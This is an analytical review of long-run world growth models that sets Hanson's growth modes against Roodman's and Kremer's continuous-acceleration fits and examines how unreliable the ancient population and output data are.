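where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a). The weight w rises from 10% to 90% while y doubles 6.3/a times relative to x. Halving a therefore makes the transition last twice as long.

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Became the larger term | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth of output due to the mode | Transition power a |
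|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | 152-fold (over animal brains) | 480-fold | – |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 246-fold | 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 CE | 144-fold | over 590-fold | 0.094 |

These results are from May 2000, with Hanson's counts of doublings converted into multiples. The average error is 1.7%, and the total squared error is 8.5% lower than for the sum of four terms, which uses the same number of constants.

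With a = 2.4, the change to farming took about 2,400 years, or between two and three doublings of the farming economy. With a = 0.094, the change to industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, or 68 doublings at the final industrial rate. Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth relative to the growth rate of the mode that followed each.

The constants imply that world output grew by about 0.5% a year in 1700, 1.1% in 1800, 2.5% in 1900 and 5% in 2000. Hanson's preferred model thus treats the past three centuries as one continuous acceleration, much as a gradualist would, except that growth levels off at 11% unless another mode begins. World growth has not followed this path so far. The model gives 5.7% for 2026, while the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1%.

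### What a growth mode might be

Many activities grow faster than the economy as a whole, but Hanson observes that they nearly always slow down when the size of the economy starts to limit them. In his account, a new mode begins when one such activity keeps growing at its faster rate and changes the rest of the economy so much that total growth rises to match. In the 2004 essay, he leaves writing, printing, steam engines and electricity off the list of fundamental changes because each was part of a mode and did not raise the growth rate by itself.

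This account fits the rise of farming well. Farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming overtook foraging. The two ways of life competed for land and labour, so it makes sense that farming replaced foraging quickly. Farming and industry, by contrast, benefited each other, because better farming released workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

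It suits industry less well, as Hanson partly admits. If the industrial mode became the larger term only in 2020, much of the economy outside agriculture must belong to the old mode. The formula makes the problem worse, because in 2000 the industrial term was about a ninth of the size of the farming term, yet total output was nearly 600 times the farming term. Sectors of a real economy don't add up this way. The 6.3-year doubling time is better understood as a constant that gives the curve the right shape than as the measurable growth rate of some industry.

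Hanson looked for an activity that was already growing at the industrial era's rate before the industrial transition. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that the industrial mode depends on specialists exchanging written knowledge. But important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so anyone looking for a match can choose among several rates.

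Hanson also needs to explain why a faster mode did not start earlier. His simplest answer is that a mode cannot work until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. Farming may have needed a dense enough population of foragers, and industry may have needed enough farmers. In another version, a larger economy has more chances to discover the next mode. In both versions, the size of the economy affects when growth speeds up, but not how fast the economy grows within a mode. This brings back part of the scale effect that the exponential equation leaves out.

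The fitted formulas contain no such threshold. Roodman points out that in the sum of exponentials, the growth processes behind every later revolution were already present among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. They differed only in starting size and speed, and so took different lengths of time to become visible. This is hard to believe of industry, because the 15-year term, extrapolated back from today's output, equals one person's subsistence income around 1460 and less than that in earlier years. Roodman adds that the sum can be derived from a system of linear differential equations, which would give it some theoretical basis, but that Hanson does not use this derivation.

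### Are the periods really exponential?

History could fall into distinct periods without the growth rate being constant within each one. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) also divides the population record into three stages, but finds hyperbolic growth in each. It rejects the idea that populations stagnated and then took off. The earliest stage has so few population estimates that the choice between a slow exponential and a slow hyperbola there depends mostly on which estimates an author accepts.

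*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) supports Hanson for part of the record. It finds that world population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then faster than exponentially. But its doubling time for those seven thousand years is about 1,900 years, twice Hanson's figure for farming, and the acceleration begins in the middle of what he treats as a single growth mode.

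In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes testing his model against archaeology. Many researchers believed that human behaviour changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago. His model has no growth mode starting then, and he expects growth to have risen smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. He cites finds that date modern behaviour much earlier, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembles later farming villages.

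These finds count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but they are also awkward for the May 2000 fit, in which the change to farming took only 2,400 years. A change lasting tens of thousands of years would need a transition power close to the industrial transition's 0.094, which gives about 61,000 years. A model of continuous acceleration would also predict gradual change over such a period.

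The low average errors are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because both of Hanson's versions have eight constants and a hyperbola has at most three. The sum has four sizes and four doubling times, while the CES version has three of each and two transition powers. Part of the gap between 10% and 1.7% therefore comes from flexibility, an issue the researcher Paul Christiano has also raised.

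Hanson does not specify an error model either. He notes that most of what the model misses looks like fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring points then tend to be off in the same direction, so the 54 points hold less information than 54 independent points would. Without an error model, he also cannot give margins of error for the doubling times of 909 and 6.3 years. The fit shows that a few exponential periods can reproduce the record closely, but it gives no probability that they are the right description.

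### Projecting the next mode

Hanson assumes that a future transition would resemble past ones in how much growth speeds up and in how much output rises beforehand. He treats the past values as draws from a fixed distribution. In the CES model, growth sped up by factors of 152, 246 and 144 in the three past transitions. Dividing the latest period's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives his projected doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow about seven-million-fold in a year.

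Hanson calls this "remarkably precise", but the three values, though similar in size, don't all measure the same kind of growth. The speed-up of 152 compares foraging with the evolution of animal brains. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million, so together they imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. Hanson concedes that this is not obviously growth in world output. The other two values are economic, but the speed-up of 144 depends on a 6.3-year doubling time that the world economy has yet to reach.

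Other readings of the same history give very different results:

| How the next speed-up is chosen | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| CES model: 144 to 246, starting from 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Sum of four terms: 4 to 270, starting from 15 years | 2.6 weeks to 4 years |
| Growth as observed: 60 to 250, starting from 15 years | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Speed-ups that shrink fourfold each time: 250, 60, then 15 | 1 year |

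The first two rows come from models that fit the data almost equally well. In the sum of exponentials, the speed-up from a 58-year doubling time to a 15-year one is small, and if the next speed-up is equally small, output will double every four years. The CES version merges the two modern steps into one large step, which removes the possibility of a slow new mode. The choice of formula can also account for much of the change in Hanson's own forecasts. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave a doubling time "between one month and four years". By April 2000 his forecast was a doubling time of weeks, and a later abstract of the paper gives days, though it says the pattern only "weakly suggests" this.

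The third row uses the speed-ups from Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. In the passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, he starts from a 15-year doubling time and arrives at a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. His range is closer to the one given by the six-year doubling time in his model.

In the last row, Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* keeps the two historical speed-ups but treats them as a declining series. The essay finds some support for the result in computing, where many quantities already double in about a year, just as scientific journals grew at the industrial rate before the economy did. Hanson also mentions that computer hardware has doubled every one to two years. If a new mode takes its speed from an activity growing inside the old economy, as in his account, a doubling time of one or two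 years seems a better guess than two weeks.

The date of the next transition is no more certain than its speed. If industry raises output by as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the CES model puts the transition in 1996 or 1976, but none occurred in either year. When Hanson instead counts doublings of the mode's own term in the model during the period when that mode dominates, the dates become 2067 and 2075. Comparisons with animal brains give 2072 or 2120, depending on the measure. When he refitted the models to data ending in 1900, their estimates of timing were also less reliable than their estimates of growth rates. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the extrapolation a reasonable best guess but acknowledges that there is no strong reason for modes to follow a pattern at all.

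Hanson's 2004 essay describes what such a transition would look like if it were as smooth as the transition to industry. World growth is steady for decades, with no sign of the coming change, and is 6% in 2040. In 2041 it rises no more than it might in an ordinary good year. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. Hanson suggests that the most likely cause would be machines that can replace human labour.

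### A series of modes can also end in a singularity

Hanson projects only one more mode, and he expects growth to meet physical limits within a few decades of its arrival. Roodman remarks that extending the reasoning to further modes would also produce a singularity. If each mode lasts nine doublings and grows 150 times faster than the one before, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks lasts 21 weeks, the next about a day, and the one after that less than ten minutes. Infinitely many modes would take less than five months in total, so output would become infinite at a definite date even though growth is exponential within each mode.

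The fitted table already shows this tendency. Output doubled 8.9 times under foraging, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. Across the transitions, the growth rate therefore rose roughly as output to the power 0.9, close to the B = 1 of Kremer's model. Long-range forecasts depend on whether later speed-ups remain as large. In the Foresight Institute's declining series, a speed-up by a factor of 15 would be followed by factors of about 4 and then about 1, so growth would settle at a constant, though very high, rate. Two economic transitions are too few to tell a constant series from a declining one.

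## Curve fits: history as one continuous acceleration

Hanson's fit gives each era its own growth rate, while the alternative uses a single equation for all of history, growth rate = s × Y^B, where Y is output and B is positive. Researchers have fitted this equation in three ways: by drawing a curve through output at each date, by comparing growth with the size of the economy, and by modelling the random shocks that make output depart from any smooth curve.

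Drawing the curve is the simplest. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, plot population up to 1970 and world output up to 2000 on such a scale, and both lines bend upwards. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) goes further and fits a hyperbola to world output from 1 to 1973 CE, in billions of 1990 dollars:

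output = 227,906 / (1987 − year)

This curve accounts for 99.56% of the variation in output, and a similar one accounts for 99.91% of the variation in population. These percentages are weak evidence of a good fit across the whole period. Output in 1973 was about 200 times its level in year 1, so nearly all the variation comes from the last few decades. For the year 1000, the formula gives $231 billion, almost twice the $120 billion in Roodman's series, but an error of that size barely affects the percentage. The formula also gives infinite output in 1987.

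The same paper finds that output follows a quadratic hyperbola more closely, with the square of the years left in the denominator. In the general solution, output is proportional to the years left raised to the power −1/B, so a simple hyperbola has B = 1 and a quadratic one has B = 0.5. AI Impacts gets a similar result from DeLong's output series. Each doubling of the world economy multiplied the yearly increase in output by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. Neither source gives a margin of error for its estimate.

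### Kremer's regression

Kremer regressed the average growth rate of world population on population at the start of the period, rather than on the date, for 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990. The coefficient was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.03, so each additional billion people was associated with growth about half a percentage point faster. The coefficient would have been zero if technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population. The intercept was close to zero, so the growth rate was roughly proportional to population.

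The coefficient is 0.54 for the period after 200 BCE alone, so the result does not depend on the oldest figures. Two other population series give 0.50 and 0.52, and a third, with only five observations, gives 0.82. Kremer points out that random errors in the data weaken the measured link between population and growth. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow faster than they did.

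A straight-line regression assumes that the exponent B is 1. Kremer instead let B vary and again minimised the squared errors. He estimates B at 1.22 (standard error 0.11) with data up to 1960, and at 1.03 with the full sample, which runs to 1990. Both estimates are weighted towards longer periods, in which short-run fluctuations average out. Without the weights, they become 0.91 and 1.43 respectively. He warns that the likelihood is "fairly flat", meaning that quite different exponents fit almost equally well.

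*Models of the World human population growth* (2009) reports that the growth rate rose in line with population until there were about three billion people, peaked at 2.1% a year and then fell. This is a good reason to stop in 1960, because a regression that includes later decades averages over two opposite relations. However, the shorter sample can show a break in 1800, while Kremer's full sample shows no significant break at the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that research may have become more productive around 1800, or that a group of related inventions arrived together. Either explanation would partly support the idea of growth modes.

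### Why least squares mishandles shocks

Least squares treats growth in each period as a systematic part plus an independent random error. This is a poor model when growth depends on population size, because a shock that changes the population also changes growth in every later year.

Suppose B = 1 and a population is initially growing at 1% a year. Without shocks, it is five times as large after 80 years. If a run of good harvests makes it 10% larger at the start, it initially grows at 1.1% and ends up 83% above the path without shocks. If an epidemic makes it 10% smaller, it ends up 36% below that path. Equal and opposite shocks therefore spread the possible outcomes much further upwards than downwards, which an error term with the same thin tail on both sides cannot represent.

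The method also gives inconsistent answers for periods of different length. If growth over five years follows Kremer's regression equation, growth over ten years does not, because the shock in the first five years has already altered growth in the next five. Kremer acknowledged in his footnotes that shocks carry over in this way, and he also noted that growth speeds up within each period. When he used only periods of about 200 years, the coefficient on population doubled to 1.11.

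### Shocks at every moment

Roodman set out to remove these inconsistencies. His technical paper carries the date June 2020, and he posted it to a preprint server in May 2026, but its data end in 2019. In his model, the growth of output over any short interval has three parts:

growth = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

The term s × Y^B represents reinvestment, the part of output that goes into making the economy more productive. The constant δ is usually negative and represents depreciation, which happens when tools wear out and people forget skills. The shocks are independent of one another, and their typical size is σ × Y^(B/2), where σ is another constant.

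A computer can simulate a history in very short steps. At each step it calculates growth from current output, adds a random shock and updates output. The next step starts from the new level, so every shock affects all later growth, as it should. Roodman plots twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. One takes off by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE.

Roodman chose the size of the shocks so that Y^(−B) would follow a process that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that financial economists later adopted. An exact formula therefore gives the probability of any level of GWP at a later date, given its level at an earlier one, so the constants can be estimated without simulation. Roodman uses maximum likelihood, choosing the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the observed series most probable, with the probability of each observation calculated from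 the one before. The method works with gaps of any length, which matters because the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

To compare the methods, Roodman generated artificial histories in which B was 0.552. Maximum likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, compared with 0.136 for least squares. He notes that, in theory, maximum likelihood was bound to do better because he had generated the histories from his own model. The exercise measures how much precision the method adds if the model is right.

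### The estimates

Roodman fits the model to four versions of the GWP series. The explosion year in the table is the year by which output has become infinite in half of the model's possible futures, starting from GWP in 2019. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Start of series | Data after 1950 | Observations | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 100 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
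| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 38 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 97 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 35 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |

He mildly prefers the last row. Before language developed, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them, so one set of constants may not suit both periods. He uses data for every tenth year because annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse, and the model doesn't include such reversals. When a weak year follows an unusually good one, growth appears to slow as the economy gets larger, which lowers the estimate of B.

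All four fits decisively reject exponential growth, modeled as a constant average growth rate with random shocks. For the preferred series, the test statistic is 61.7, well above the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. Data choices change B by up to 0.2 but never bring it close to zero.

Errors in the ancient figures appear to change the results only modestly. Roodman gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. When he also cuts the earliest GWP figures by 63%, with smaller cuts for later dates, B falls from 0.55 to 0.49 and the median explosion year moves from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures by the same factor gives a B of 0.62 and a median year of 2043. DeLong's series, which ends in 2000, gives a B of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for Roodman's series cut off in the same year.

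Recent data affect the date more. If his own series stops in 2000, the median explosion year is 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of observations moves it to 2047.

The fitted B is also evidence about how hard ideas are to find. If the inputs other than technology have constant returns, so that doubling them all doubles output, a B of 0.55 corresponds to a φ of about 0.2 in Roodman's version of the equation for ideas. This means past discoveries have slightly helped new ones over the long run. His estimate from modern US data was about −3, which would correspond to a B of only 0.15. Research may have become less productive in the past century, or the long-run estimate may reflect causes of acceleration that have little to do with research.

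Extending the series to a million years creates a problem that is not apparent from the estimates of B. With annual data for recent years, the fitted constants imply that depreciation exceeds reinvestment when GWP is below about $77 million, enough to keep roughly 190,000 people at subsistence. The series begins at $50 million, so growth could start only through luck, and Roodman calculates a 98% chance that output would never have taken off. In the preferred fit from 10,000 BCE, that chance is below one in a billion. Roodman suggests that the million-year result may mean humanity was lucky, since only a species that took off could ask the question, or that the model is too simple for so long a period. The second explanation seems more likely, because the model cannot represent population settling at the level that food supplies allow.

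### Growth today against the fitted curve

The constants can be tested against the present with one line of arithmetic. In the million-year fit with annual recent data, s is 0.000149 and B is 0.518. GWP in 2019 was about $73,600 billion, and 73,600^0.518 is 332. Reinvestment therefore adds

0.000149 × 332 = 0.049

or 4.9% a year, and depreciation subtracts only 0.004 percentage points. Recorded growth from 2018 to 2019 was 2.9%. The preferred fit misses by more, since it implies growth of about 7%.

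Much of the urgency in the forecasts comes from this gap. The time left before output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × growth rate). At 4.9% growth, that is 39 years from 2019, or 2058, close to the median of 2060. At the recorded 2.9%, it is 67 years, or 2086. Using the recorded rate also moves the preferred fit's date from the mid-2040s to the early 2080s. The forecast dates are therefore doubtful even if the estimated B is right, because they assume a starting growth rate well above the recorded one.

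Bad luck does not easily explain the gap. In Roodman's model, a shock can lower output but not the growth rate at a given level of output. After a recession, growth should return almost at once to the fitted curve, so decades of growth below the curve would require repeated bad shocks.

The next table extends the comparison to the whole series. Recorded growth is the average for each period. Fitted growth is the rate the constants imply at the geometric mean of the economy's sizes at the start and end of the period. All rates are percentages a year with continuous compounding.

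| Period | Recorded growth | Million-year fit | Preferred fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
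| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1950–1970 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1970–1990 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 1990–2019 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

A single equation with only a few constants follows growth rates from a few thousandths of a percent to several percent. But its errors persist for long periods. Growth was above both curves while farming spread, below them from year 1 to 1700, and far above them from 1870 to 1970. After the Second World War, the economy grew more than twice as fast as either curve implies for its size. Growth then slowed and fell below the curves, which kept rising.

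### Tests of the fit

Roodman tests for such patterns formally. For each observation, he calculates its percentile in the distribution that the fitted model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and knowing one should not help predict the next.

The fits with data for every tenth year after 1950 pass the test for an even spread, while those with annual data fail it. Roodman cautions that the former may pass only because they have fewer observations. All four versions fail the test for independence. In the preferred version, a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Its percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fall steadily from 1960. Roodman's forecasts from earlier data alone miss in the same directions.

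The model's large shocks also make an even spread easier to achieve. With the preferred constants, the standard deviation of a single year's growth is about 10 percentage points for an economy of the size reached in 2019, whereas recorded annual growth has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. Output rose by 37% from 2010 to 2019, roughly half of what the preferred fit implies, but the modelled shocks are so large that 2019 still falls at about the 23rd percentile. The shocks are this large because Roodman, to keep the mathematics solvable, made their size depend on the same B as growth itself. He says this may lead the model to misjudge how random history has been.

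For the same reason, it is only moderately reassuring that actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. Growth takes off thousands of years earlier in some of those histories than in others. In the median history, GWP becomes infinite in 1527, with a standard error of more than three thousand years.

### Population and income per head

For world population since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates a B of 0.56, about half of the 1.03 in Kremer's full sample. The difference may come from Roodman's longer series, which runs to 2019 and adds nearly three decades in which population rose and its growth rate fell. The change of method probably explains little of the difference, because least squares was almost unbiased in the simulations. The median explosion year for population is 2175, more than a century later than for GWP.

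The model does worse with income per head. B is 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, which Roodman uses as a stand-in for the most advanced economy of each era. The world figure is high because incomes rose suddenly after thousands of years near subsistence. To reproduce that rise, the fitted curve must be so steep that half of the histories simulated from 10,000 BCE reach infinite income before 6600 BCE. Roodman had expected difficulty because societies invest output, not output per head. Income per head also depends on the balance between population and technology, which a one-variable equation leaves out.

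In *Human wealth evolution*, Sibani and Rasmussen (2020) get closer fits for individual countries over a shorter period. They argue that richer societies spend part of their wealth on better communication, which lets people cooperate more intensively and create wealth faster. Their equation adds a small constant growth rate to a term with B = 1. Fitted to about eight centuries of income per head, it gives infinite income in 2026 for the United Kingdom, 2045 for France and 2023 for Sweden.

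The agreement between the three dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Sibani and Rasmussen assume B = 1, so their fits cannot show whether a lower value would match the data as well. They chose three countries whose institutions had been fairly stable, and they report relatively bad fits for Italy and Turkey, where industrial society arrived abruptly in the nineteenth century. The dates are also less stable than the paper's abstract suggests. British data up to 1750 give roughly the final date, but the French and Swedish data do so only when extended to about 1950.

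### Comparison with a sequence of modes

Roodman's test rejects one constant growth rate for all of history, but not Hanson's sequence of modes. Sibani and Rasmussen mention, but do not test, an alternative to their own account that is similar to Hanson's. In this alternative, overlapping technologies each grow exponentially and together produce faster than exponential growth without a singularity.

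The published measures of fit do not settle the matter either. Hanson's average errors measure how far output at each date lies from a fixed curve. If a plague sets the world back by a century, the curve is wrong at every date until output catches up. Roodman compares each observation with a prediction based on the one before, so the same plague counts as an error only once. This is fairer to a model in which history can drift away from its expected path, but it puts his results on a different scale from Hanson's. He also uses only four constants, half as many as Hanson.

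The table of growth rates allows a rough comparison of the two models for the farming era. Hanson's doubling time of 909 years means growth of 0.08% a year. Between 5000 BCE and 1700, the average recorded rate ranged from 0.04% to 0.19% depending on the period, while the preferred continuous fit rises from 0.04% to 0.36%. For the last centuries of the era, Hanson's constant rate is too low and the continuous fit's rate is too high, and neither is clearly closer. Both models overestimate present growth.

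No one appears to have compared the two models in a common statistical test. A fair test would add random shocks to the sequence-of-modes model, fit both models to the same observations, and compare how probable each makes the data, with a penalty for extra constants. It should also allow for disturbances that last for centuries. A sequence of modes would produce the long runs of misses in Roodman's fit, but so could a continuous acceleration with slow-moving disturbances.

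## How far the historical data can decide between the models

Hanson's model of growth modes and Roodman's model of continuous acceleration differ most over the millennia between the spread of farming and about 1700. Hanson's predicts a roughly constant growth rate during that time, while Roodman's predicts a slowly rising one. A statistical test comparing the two models would therefore depend on figures from a period when few societies counted their people and none measured output.

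### Population times income

Researchers estimate ancient output by multiplying a population figure by an assumed income per person. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Roodman takes population from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 multiplied guessed densities by the area people inhabited. For example, a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres gives a million people in 300,000 BCE. For later dates up to 1900, Roodman and Kremer rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*.

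For income per person, Roodman assumes $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and earlier, and then follows the economist Angus Maddison, whose figure for 1 CE is $467. Income rises by only 17% in ten thousand years, so almost all the growth in ancient output comes from the population figures. Between Maddison's dates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. This probably gives the wrong result for the Black Death. World income in his series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think income in Europe rose after the plague.

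DeLong instead derived ancient incomes from population growth. He used a linear relation from the period between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. Roodman objects that economies in those decades were escaping the limits that had governed earlier ones. In Maddison's figures, incomes fall by 3% between years 1 and 1000 and then rise by 25% by 1500, while DeLong's method gives rises of 22% and 4% over the same periods. Part of the acceleration after 1000 therefore depends on the choice of method.

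DeLong also added a quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods that ordinary statistics miss. This raises modern growth by 0.7 percentage points a year and leaves earlier growth unchanged, so the Industrial Revolution looks more like a break. Roodman omits the adjustment because goods also improved before 1800.

The figures for foragers are weaker still. Hanson replaced Deevey's numbers with newer ones, but Roodman doubts that they are better. The genetic estimate for 2 million BCE covers only the breeding population from which modern people descend, and many more people may have been alive. The estimate of half a million people, which Hanson dated to 750,000 BCE, seems to contain an arithmetical error, because the density and area behind it multiply to 9.65 million. If the error is in the total rather than the density, there were more people then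 than in 10,000 BCE, and most of the period covered by Hanson's foraging mode had no growth.

*Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) gives margins of error that Roodman uses to weight his data. They are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700 and ±5% for 1900, but the paper does not state how likely the true value is to lie within them. Taken literally, the margin for 10,000 BCE allows any population from zero to eight million. Roodman does not use the population series that comes with these margins because much of it is interpolated, and a curve fitted to interpolated values partly recovers the formula that produced them.

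### Population figures that already contain a growth curve

Published estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, largely because their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that these margins are too wide. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) finds that most of the national figures before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged this: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For Burma they cite a count of houses in 1783 and censuses from 1871 onwards, yet their series begins in 400 BCE. Some places have better records, and Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy mentions the censuses of ancient China and Rome.

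Where McEvedy and Jones had no evidence, they often gave one country the growth rate of another. According to Guinnane, 35% of countries in their atlas have the same growth rate between years 1 and 1000, and Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. Errors in different countries therefore tend to add up in the world total instead of cancelling out.

McEvedy and Jones also chose some figures because they fitted a curve. They defended their world total for 1 CE partly by saying that it lay closer to the exponential curve they believed everyone accepted. Guinnane concludes that they wanted their figures to show population growing at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. Anyone who uses the atlas to test whether growth was exponential before 1500 is therefore partly testing this assumption, which biases the result in favour of growth modes.

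Maddison's work is a weak independent check because he kept most of the atlas's national figures, revising 23% of those for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Roodman notes that Maddison preferred higher figures for Asia in 1 CE. Those figures would make growth over the following millennium even slower than in Roodman's series, where it is already well below what either model implies.

Kremer argued that random errors in the data weaken the measured link between population and growth, so the true link is probably stronger. This argument holds only if the errors are unrelated to the true populations. Guinnane shows that they are related, if only because the atlas rounds large populations more coarsely than small ones. Errors from copying growth rates or fitting a curve could bias the measured link in either direction.

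### What the figures before 1700 show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traces Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He still tests what the estimates would imply if they were right, by estimating B from data that start in 10,000 BCE and adding later observations one at a time.

With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. B is not significantly greater than zero until the data extend to about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight makes B significantly positive for most end dates, but mainly because of one observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that observation, the data before the Industrial Revolution are again compatible with exponential growth.

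Garfinkel's interval for B excludes Kremer's value of 1 but comes close to Roodman's estimates of 0.55 for output and 0.56 for population. Garfinkel would count the data as consistent with hyperbolic growth if B were not significantly below 0.5, which is roughly the top of his interval. His regression is therefore poor evidence against acceleration weaker than Kremer's. He accepted Roodman's objection that the question is whether B exceeds zero, and said he had begun by testing B = 1 and never fully rewrote the review. He also used ordinary error terms, which do not let shocks carry over into later growth.

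Adding the modern data makes B clearly positive, but a positive B does not show that growth rose gradually. Garfinkel points out that a history with no growth until 1700 and 2% growth afterwards also produces a positive B. For example, if an economy of size 1 grows at 0.05% a year and an economy of size 1,000 grows at 3%, the exponent connecting them is 0.59, whether growth rose gradually or jumped once. Kremer's and Roodman's estimates from the full series have the same limitation.

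Christiano, who discussed the review with Garfinkel at length, prefers to compare growth in widely separated periods. In Roodman's series, output grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over the previous ten thousand years, but the series shows only fiftyfold growth. The early figures are uncertain, but Christiano doubts that they could be wrong by that much.

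This comparison is less reliable than it looks because both periods depend on the figure for 1 CE. If output only doubled between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the earlier period would give about sixtyfold growth, which is close to the recorded amount. Christiano accepts that the figure for 1 CE may be wrong by a factor of two or more, and that the inference fails if it is. The table applies the published error margins to population in 1 CE and 1700, and leaves income and the starting population unchanged.

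| True population compared with the estimates | Growth a year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth a year, 1–1700 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to them | 0.039% | 0.095% |
| 75% higher in 1 CE, 25% lower in 1700 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 75% lower in 1 CE, 25% higher in 1700 | 0.025% | 0.19% |

The margins of error allow anything from no acceleration to a growth rate that rises more than sevenfold. Some acceleration remains more likely, because the data would fit no acceleration only if they contained large errors in opposite directions. Roodman's check on errors in the ancient data does not cover errors of this kind, since he moved all the early figures up or down together.

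Even a real acceleration between these two periods would be at most weak evidence for the continuous model. Hanson's model also implies slower average growth before 1 CE than after it, because the first period includes thousands of years in which most people were still foragers. To separate the models, researchers would need to know whether growth sped up within the farming era, which is the question the atlas is least suited to answer. Cold Takes calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems fair for the series as a whole, but it seems to overstate the fit before 1700.

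### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate population changes without the atlas by dating bones, charcoal and other remains and counting how many come from each period. After correcting for the fact that older material is more likely to have disappeared, they can treat more remains as a sign of more people. Garfinkel read the graphs in published studies of China and other regions but did not fit models to the underlying data.

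Most of the graphs show a large burst of population growth, which the researchers often attribute to the beginning of intensive farming. In many regions, population then levelled off or declined. Over the few thousand years around a burst, the average growth rate was about equal to the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. Some farming populations therefore seem to have grown this fast thousands of years earlier, which counts against smooth acceleration within a region.

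The pattern does not fit a growth mode well either, because a mode requires steady growth after the burst. Garfinkel thinks it more likely that growth in each era was irregular but stayed below a rough upper limit. That limit was higher for farmers than for foragers, and highest for industrial societies.

Regional bursts also do not imply a burst in world population. If ten regions with equal populations each double once, one after another at 500-year intervals, world population grows by 10% in the first interval, 9% in the second and 5% in the last. Roodman found the radiocarbon evidence the most interesting part of the review and considers it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

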